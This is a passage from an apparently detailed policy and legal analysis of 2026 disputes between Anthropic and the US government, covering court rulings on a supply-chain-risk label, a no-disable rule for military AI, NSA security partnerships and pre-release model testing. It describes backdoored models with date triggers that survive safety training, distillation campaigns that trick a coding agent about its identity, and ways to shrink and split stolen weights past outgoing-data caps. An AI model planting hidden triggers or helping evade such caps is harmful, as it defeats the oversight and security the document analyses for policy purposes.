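The government may not punish a company for protected speech. Anthropic had to prove that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures against it. If it did, the government could still avoid liability by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had written of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into a threat to national security, partly because Anthropic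 was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the records until after the argument had become public.

The government reasonably replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the penalties came only when it rejected a contract term. Lin answered by citing the government's court filing, in which the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract required. If that was the real fear, she reasoned, signing the contract would not have removed it, so the refusal to sign could not explain the label. Her reasoning is clever but not quite conclusive, because a supplier that accepts its customer's terms gives the customer some reason to trust it.

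The government's other conduct is stronger evidence. Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. Two days after Michael called the company an unacceptable threat, he thought a deal was close. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The Pentagon also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". But the Pentagon's own index dates the press article about the memo to 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination.

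Lin found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252 either. She read the law as covering hidden attacks by hostile parties, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth was supposed to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work, but his notices to six committees did not discuss this. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead.

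She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, because it gave the company no chance to respond before acting. A short exchange might have cleared up what she called a "core misunderstanding" of how Claude works. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

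### The D.C. Circuit's majority

Anthropic fared worse in Washington, where a three-judge panel declined on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of having courts manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude under section 4713, despite Lin's injunction against the other label.

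Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the final opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their argument depends on the breadth of section 4713. Its phrase "any person" can include a patriotic American company. Its list of dangerous conduct ends with to "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority gave both verbs their ordinary dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's definitions of "manipulate" as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court, but it gives page references for its quotations.

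Under those definitions, training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as designing the product to withhold some of its functions from the user. Anthropic's good intentions do not matter because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in the words of the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny.

The majority also said that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks "on more than one occasion", and that the dispute over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The evidence about refusals is weaker than it sounds. The incident that the government repeatedly cited in California, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved only the commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

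The majority found that Hegseth did not have to choose a milder measure. He could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. The majority also treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March and Hegseth had considered the company's response before he refused on 3 June to change his decision. On free speech, the majority found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

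Katsas and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, since that law is narrower. But the two courts' views of the motive for the exclusion are hard to reconcile, perhaps partly because they were reviewing different things. Lin considered the label together with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which are full of anger at Anthropic's public stance. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion under one procurement law, and a demand for a contract term looks much more like ordinary purchasing.

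### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had sat on the panel that refused to suspend the exclusion in April, but she dissented in September. She thought Anthropic did not meet even the broader definition in section 4713. The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she interpreted it in light of those terms. CCIA quotes her as saying that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" and did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

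She also argued that the majority's definition would cover contractors that had deceived nobody. If a contractor sold the Pentagon a product with a usage limit it was willing and able to enforce, and the Pentagon decided the limit was unreasonable, the contractor would count as certain to "manipulate" the product. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would know that if it refused the defence secretary's demands, it would "risk being designated a national security threat".

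The majority has a partial answer: besides establishing that the definition is met, the head of the agency must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. That protection is weak if courts accept a "clean break" as sufficient reason to reject the alternatives. The wording of the law is a bigger problem for Henderson. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in the older law but "any person" and "manipulate" in the newer one, and judges usually assume that such changes are deliberate. The newer list also includes extracting data, which a supplier could do without malice. Her reading fits the law's purpose better, although some of the wording is easier to reconcile with the majority's.

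On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. Meanwhile, at both sides' request, another appeals court had put the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

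For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling stops other agencies from carrying out Trump's order and removes Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. A company that builds both fighter jets and airliners can therefore use Claude on the airliners, but not on its Pentagon work.

### What a supplier can change after delivery

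The Pentagon's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael's memo of 2 March warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the warning in a declaration to the California court on 17 March. Anthropic then gave evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk in future updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

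The remaining concern was the next version of the model. The "model poisoning" the Pentagon feared is technically possible. A malicious developer could train a model to behave normally except when a particular phrase or date appeared in the prompt. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

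Testing is better at measuring how often a model refuses realistic prompts than at finding hidden triggers. If 3,000 realistic prompts produce no refusals, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the model refuses fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. The same result is almost no evidence about whether the model has a hidden trigger that none of the prompts contained. Lin gave considerable weight to the Pentagon's testing, and the government submitted no evidence that the testing was inadequate. She was entitled to decide the case on that record, but it probably makes the tests look more reliable than they are.

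Still, any developer could poison a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. At the oral argument in May, Katsas was troubled that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both concerns also apply to ChatGPT and Gemini. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust. She spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a judgment about how Anthropic's managers might behave, so testing Claude cannot settle it.

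Training can also limit a model openly. Anthropic told the California court that its two limits were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit emphasised that Anthropic also trains Claude on a written "constitution", whose principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic cannot detect when an officer breaches a contract on a classified network, but a model trained to respect privacy might not readily comply with a request to track protesters, even if the contract allowed it and nobody at Anthropic had foreseen it.

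In that sense training is influence, and it continues to work where the developer has no access. It is also unavoidable, because teaching a model to refuse some requests is much like teaching it to follow instructions, so the Pentagon cannot buy a useful model that its developer has not shaped. If shaping alone made a supplier a security risk, every AI company would be one. Henderson's emphasis on deception offers a more workable distinction. The Pentagon can test for a declared refusal, argue about it and price it into a contract, but people outside the company may not know that a hidden one exists.

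The majority's best reply is that the Pentagon can reject a new version that refuses too much and keep the old one, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Axios reported a similar point from the oral argument, that AI would be "totally different" three months later. A customer that needs a new model every few months depends on its supplier's goodwill, even if the supplier can never alter the old one. Having several suppliers reduces that dependence, and the Pentagon had several by May.

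### The no-disable rule

On 5 June, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider Anthropic's exclusion, Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy in a memorandum, NSPM-11. Section 2(c) prohibits blocking, degrading or secretly changing military AI. Material changes need the government's approval. Section 3(b) adds a clause on terminating contracts.

Suppose the Pentagon uses Larkfield-3, a model from the invented company Larkfield, through Larkfield's own servers, and Larkfield later adds a filter that blocks targeting questions. That would plainly break the rule. Now suppose the Pentagon has Larkfield-3 on a classified network, and Larkfield offers a successor, Larkfield-4, with a written warning that it refuses more targeting questions. The rule would probably not apply, because Larkfield has hidden nothing and the Pentagon can keep the old model, although the Pentagon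 would have a worse choice of models than it wanted. A contract clause against targeting is harder to classify. It puts no technical block on the model, but an official could use the D.C. Circuit's definition of "deny" to argue that withholding permission is a way of blocking.

Before Trump wrote the rule, Claude already met most of its requirements, because Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed. The rule may be more awkward for OpenAI, which runs its own checks alongside its model, than it would have been for Anthropic.

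The government's dependence on its suppliers, which Nguyen describes, helps explain why the White House wanted such a rule. Unlike an ordinary buyer, an army in the middle of a campaign may be unable to replace an unreliable supplier. The rule does not settle Nguyen's question of who decides what is lawful, but it takes away a company's technical means of acting on its own view of the law. In practice, this leaves the executive branch to judge its own operations unless Congress or a court intervenes.

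Horowitz found that both presidents' memoranda hold commanders responsible. That is a good argument for the rule, since an officer who must answer for an air strike needs the model to behave as it did in testing. But the officer also needs the developer to correct dangerous faults quickly, which is a reason to apply the rule carefully, because a long approval process could leave a known fault in service.

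Ending a contract is a much narrower remedy than labeling the supplier a supply chain risk. Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, and doing so does not signal to the company's other customers that it is a security threat. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of measures announced in February and March would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

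## Government help in protecting AI companies from spies

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its own networks, the US government still had a strong interest in keeping Claude's weights away from foreign spies. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the memorandum that contains the no-disable rule, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form voluntary security partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by 3 October 2026.

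### What a foreign service would want

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The owner still has the original, so it may not notice the theft.

Stolen weights go out of date when the next model appears, but research secrets can stay useful for longer because a better training method improves every later model. Many of these secrets fit in a short document or an employee's memory, so foreign intelligence services have good reason to recruit staff or put pressure on employees' relatives abroad. A spy with access to the training systems could also tamper with the data and plant the kind of hidden trigger that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might plant. The NSA defines its task as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers sabotage as well as theft.

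The clearest recent case of insider theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In 2022 and 2023 he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which took no sophisticated hacking. Others try to become insiders by getting hired under false names. Nextgov, a news site on government technology, reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs.

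The evidence on hacking from outside is less specific. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that CrowdStrike, a security company, had linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. Its figure also covers the whole technology industry, so it does not show how many hackers got near a frontier model. Security Management reported that in April Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model it had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Unauthorised use of a model is serious, but the company can end it by closing the account. None of these incidents involved a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

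### The distillation campaigns

Much more is public about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made similar accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns from China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his concern that the copying could also strip out safeguards.

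In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the civilian agency that defends government networks and critical infrastructure) followed with a detailed advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. The agencies found that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

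American developers restrict access from China, so a Chinese company sends its requests through proxies known as "transfer stations", or through resellers whose systems hide who is asking. It buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among its own developers. If one route closes, software switches to another. The company asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers, since the reasoning is more useful for training. It also checks whether the American developer has started to send it deliberately poor material. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

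The agencies concluded that distillation was "the critical core" of these companies' model development, but some of their details fit that conclusion badly. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Billions of tokens are also few next to the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, though a few good examples of reasoning can teach a model a great deal. The campaigns seem real and large, but the advisory does not show that the Chinese companies would be far behind without them. The agencies said only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

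### Six kinds of help

Section 4(c) of the memorandum lists six things that a partnership "may include", none of which is required. The whole memorandum depends on Congress providing the money.

Threat intelligence is the hardest kind of help for companies to get elsewhere, because no private security firm may lawfully intercept foreign communications on the scale that the NSA does. If the NSA intercepts a foreign hacking unit's discussion of an AI company, it can warn the company and tell it which network addresses or malicious files to look for. To protect its source, the agency either removes everything that would reveal how it got the information or briefs only employees with security clearances. The Washington Times reported in 2024 that the NSA's work with AI companies was expected to resemble its earlier work with cybersecurity firms.

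The September advisory is the best public example of this kind of help. It recommends that developers look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and for subscriptions that generate far more traffic than one person could. It also recommends that they share what they find with other developers and cloud companies, because a distiller who spreads requests over five services may look like an ordinary customer to each. Kratsios had promised in April to help the companies coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI companies. He is probably right, but better detection could still make distillation slower and more expensive.

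For government help to work, companies also have to report what they see. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum, and the company did not tell the FBI because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government, The New York Times reported a year later. An intelligence agency would have been better placed to check for such a link. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls for stronger channels for companies and government to share information.

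NSPM-11 allows for such sharing even after a company has fallen out with the government. Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including the no-disable rule. But the White House allowed exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include threat intelligence. An agency head must report each exception to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

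In a joint red-team exercise, government hackers attack a company's systems with its permission. They might start with one employee's stolen password and try to reach the weights, while the company finds out which of its alarms go off. Private firms also run these exercises well, but the NSA knows from its own operations and from watching foreign ones how a major intelligence service would attack. Little is public about any such exercise against a developer's weights. The NSA also tests what models can do, which is separate from testing the security around them.

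Vetting is more intrusive. An employer can check references and criminal records, but only the government can search intelligence files for an applicant's name or establish whether a former colleague abroad works for a security ministry. It does both for people who need clearances, and Anthropic's engineers on classified networks have been through this process. Section 4(c) refers to "assisting with personnel vetting" but does not specify the form, which might be full clearances for a few people with access to weights or just a warning when a name matches a known risk.

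Joint research is for problems "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". One candidate is a chip that keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model is running, so that even an administrator cannot copy them. Another is shielding against equipment that reads signals leaking from a computer, with which governments have decades of secret experience. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* mentions two related efforts. The NSA's AI Security Center is helping to study how to run commercial models safely on the most secret systems, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has an initiative called AI Forge that could cover robustness and control. Both could produce useful methods, but neither mainly aims to protect a company's weights.

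The government can help protect data centres by examining equipment from foreign suppliers, looking for hidden transmitters, and advising on fences, drones and power supplies. It can also send armed officers or restrict the airspace, which no company can do. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, argued in an April 2025 report that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for months, though their findings relied heavily on unnamed sources. In section 4(b), Trump ordered a plan for new high-security computing facilities, but these are for the national security agencies, not the companies' own training.

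The last item is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that supply the armed forces. The NSA already offers those companies free services. One blocks their computers from visiting known malicious web addresses, and another scans their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. The agency runs these services from its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also houses the AI Security Center, so it already has the staff and software to provide this kind of help. Developers with Pentagon contracts probably qualified before June, but section 4(c) seems to open similar support to companies without such contracts.

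### The NSA's statement of 8 December

Two months after the deadline, the NSA confirmed that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". Its statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), describes the collaboration as a way to develop the technology "at full speed with confidence". The statement does not name the companies or specify which of the six kinds of help they receive.

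The NSA issued the statement in response to press reports linking it to a pause in the companies' research on cryptography. The agency denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The statement is therefore good evidence that partnerships exist, but weak evidence about what the agency asks for in return.

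### RAND's five security levels

How much protection an AI company needs depends on who is trying to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report published by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each would probably stop.

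| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
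| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The higher levels require companies to change how they work as well as spend more. SL5 would involve isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. Section 4(c) offers that kind of help.

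The developers have published more about their targets than about independent measurements of their security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve certain kinds of access. It aimed to stop criminal groups, most insiders and broad state hacking campaigns, but explicitly excluded states that target the company with sophisticated methods. That is roughly SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends about SL2 for models that could help make weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI does not use the scale. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened security after DeepSeek's rise, with fingerprint checks, offline computers for sensitive work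 and a default ban on outside connections.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, noticed that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard about a week before announcing that it had met it. The new wording no longer required protection against some insiders who already had access to systems that handle model weights. Greenblatt welcomed the protections but objected to Anthropic quietly weakening the standard at the last minute. Gladstone's sources described AI companies with security far too weak to stop Chinese intelligence.

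These assessments are more than a year old. The companies may have improved a good deal since then, but their models have also become more valuable to steal. A company that still met only Anthropic's 2025 standard would be openly unprepared for the attackers that most concern the NSA.

### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Weights are large, which gives the defender an advantage. Suppose a spy has broken into the machines that hold Larkfield-3, the invented model from earlier, and its weights fill 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, the spy could copy them out in about 4.4 hours. If Larkfield caps outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day, the same copy would take about five and a half years. Larkfield would have plenty of time to notice, and the model would be long out of date by the time the copy finished.

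A good spy would try to shorten the copying time by storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which would make the model slightly worse but cut the file to 500 gigabytes. If the spy also found ten exits, each with its own cap on outgoing data, the copy would take 50 days. Larkfield therefore needs a single cap on all outgoing data, and someone to investigate when traffic stays close to that cap for a week.

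The cap is also hard to combine with selling access to the model, because answers have to leave the machines that hold the weights. At 2,000 bytes an answer, a cap of 1 gigabyte a day allows 500,000 answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day sends out 2 terabytes, the size of the stolen file. Larkfield can cap its research machines tightly, but the machines that serve customers need a higher limit, and the company has to check that the data leaving them contains only answers and not disguised pieces of the weights.

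A cap on outgoing data does little to stop some thefts. An employee can carry out a disk or persuade a colleague to raise the cap. A ten-page account of a training method easily fits under it. A billion tokens of model answers, enough for a serious distillation campaign, is only about 4 gigabytes of text and leaves through the same channel that serves paying customers. A spy inside the network can also use the model there, or sabotage the next one, without taking anything out.

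### Objections to the partnerships

The NSA breaks into foreign computers by exploiting flaws in software that Americans often use too. For years it kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. In 2017 an unknown group published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a month later other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If NSA hackers testing Larkfield's defences found a similar flaw in widely used software, their colleagues might want to keep it secret for use abroad, which would leave Larkfield exposed.

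The NSA's interest in the models themselves adds to the worry, because an agency that hopes to use a company's best model for espionage has an extra reason to learn about that company's systems. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The same article cites a New York Times report that the NSA was testing whether Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

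A company can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the NSA to report every flaw it finds during an exercise and bars it from using what it learns for anything except defence. Outsiders would find it hard to check that the agency had complied. A civilian agency would have fewer conflicts of interest. CISA is the obvious choice, but Horizon reported in June that it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Companies probably do need the NSA's help to protect themselves against an operation that a state treats as a top priority, despite the agency's conflict of interest.

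The companies could lose some of their best people through vetting. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Full clearances are generally open only to citizens. Suspicion can also do damage without any formal rule. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Several of its cases against academics collapsed before it ended in 2022.

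Vetting is also unreliable. Aldrich Ames, an American-born CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. Restricting what each person can access seems a better first step than screening everyone by background. If only 30 people can access the complete weights, and none of them can do so alone, a company can vet those 30 thoroughly without screening most of its researchers. This works less well for research secrets, since researchers need to discuss their methods to make progress.

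Those discussions matter for safety too. Outside researchers often need to look inside a model, or retrain it, to find out why it behaves badly, and a company worried about spies has a legitimate reason to refuse. The company could let some of them work in a secure room, and it could publish its safety methods while keeping its training methods secret. But a secure room helps only the researchers the company chooses to admit.

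One anti-distillation measure could also affect research. The September advisory recommends that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A university team that sends a model 100,000 questions to measure its honesty may look much like a distiller. If the developer's filter flags the team as one, the team will publish results about answers that ordinary users never see. Developers could avoid this by registering research accounts in advance.

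The remaining objection is that Section 4(c) is unfair. It would use public money to protect some of the most valuable companies in the world without requiring them to slow down, share their research or give the public any say in what they build. One reply is that the police protect banks without owning them, and that everyone loses if a hostile state obtains a model that is good at hacking. But banks also accept close supervision, and defence contractors that hold sensitive Pentagon data have to meet security standards and report cyberattacks within 72 hours. Section 4(c) offers AI companies similar support without those duties. Companies with Pentagon contracts may have the duties anyway, but only for the Pentagon's data, not for their own model weights. Making the help conditional on a minimum standard of security and prompt reporting of thefts would be fairer and would also make the help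 more effective.

### If someone steals the weights

A developer remains responsible for guarding its weights even if it accepts the government's help. If a thief steals them through a rented data centre, the developer's contract with the cloud company determines how the two share the loss. Under section 7(c) of NSPM-11, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company that followed the NSA's advice and still lost its weights would probably have no claim against the government, because American law generally protects agencies from lawsuits over policy judgements.

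The FBI would investigate, and prosecutors could charge the thief with economic espionage, as they charged Ding. But they can rarely bring a foreign intelligence officer to trial if he never leaves his own country, and no court can retrieve every copy of a stolen file.

A company whose model weights are stolen might not have to tell the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they must report a theft to the state only if it results in death or injury. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a material cyberattack to investors within four business days, unless the U.S. attorney general decides that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

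## NSA testing of AI models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before criminals or foreign spies had a similar model. By the end of June, Trump had given the NSA a formal role in testing such models before release, and the government had temporarily forced two newer Anthropic models off the market.

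### The agencies that obtained Mythos

About 40 organisations had access to Mythos at first, and Anthropic named only 12 of them. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources for the NSA's use of the model and one for its use elsewhere in the Pentagon. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Defense One reported that by August the NSA had negotiated exceptions with Anthropic and was using Mythos experimentally, partly to test the defences of US military networks.

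Civilian agencies had mixed success. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes the rollout across government as rocky at times, even for a key cybersecurity agency that seemed an obvious candidate. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that 150 outside defenders had access by early June. When Anthropic tried to widen the group, the White House objected, according to Westword. So although Anthropic was choosing who could use Mythos, officials already expected a say.

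Mythos gave officials an obvious reason to want to see the next such model early, but some had already been working on the idea. One plan would have had the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government. A source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said the plan predated the release of Mythos.

### CAISI's open tests

CAISI, in the Commerce Department, had been testing unreleased models since 2024. That December it published its results for OpenAI's o1. It had tested the model on 40 publicly available hacking puzzles, in which a model has to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string of text. o1 solved 45 percent of them, and the best of the other models compared solved 35 percent. Because the puzzles were public, outsiders could judge how much they resembled real hacking. But solutions to public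 puzzles often end up online too, and may be included in a model's training data.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's testing agreements in early May 2026, and that CAISI had by then renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Trump's AI action plan and the commerce secretary's directions. Less than a month later, Trump gave the NSA the leading role in testing models for hacking ability.

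### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign an order in May, but he rejected the draft hours before the signing ceremony. It called for giving the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly led the opposition to the draft. Breaking Defense quotes Sacks calling the change to 30 days "a game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

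Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

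Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but it is not quite clear which determination this is. Grammatically, it seems to be the choice of threshold. Defense One takes it to be the decision about each model. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), a letter to the government, treats it as the decision about when to share results with developers. The director probably has the main say in all three. The director need not consult the Commerce Department, though the department has a consultative role in the wider process. The order does not mention CAISI.

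Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The developer can also work with officials to choose these partners. Press reports often mistakenly treat the 30 days as the last month before public release. A developer that wanted its partners to have the model for a month before the public did would therefore show it to the government up to two months before public release.

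Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or "preclearance" for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Under section 5(c), a company also cannot enforce any part of the order in court.

### Following one model through the process

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, plans to release Larkfield-5 to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

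| Step | Who decides | Can Larkfield refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield asks whether its unfinished model is covered | Larkfield | Yes |
| The NSA tests the model's hacking ability and labels it "covered" | NSA director | No, once the NSA can use the model |
| Larkfield learns its result | The government, "as appropriate" | It cannot insist on seeing the result |
| Officials get access from 30 January | Larkfield | Yes |
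| Larkfield and officials choose the partners | Both | Yes, by leaving the programme |
| Officials ask for stronger filters or a later release | Larkfield | Yes, unless officials use another law |

If the 90 days in the abandoned draft were counted the same way, Larkfield would have had to provide the model by 1 December, when it might still have been in training.

On the day of the signing, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies could decline the program but "can't decline the label." He is right about a model already on sale, because the NSA can buy access and test it. Before release, however, the NSA can hardly test a model it can't access, so a determined company could probably avoid the label until launch day. It would then risk learning of the government's concerns after its customers had started to rely on the model.

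### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export control law to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released both on 9 June as versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

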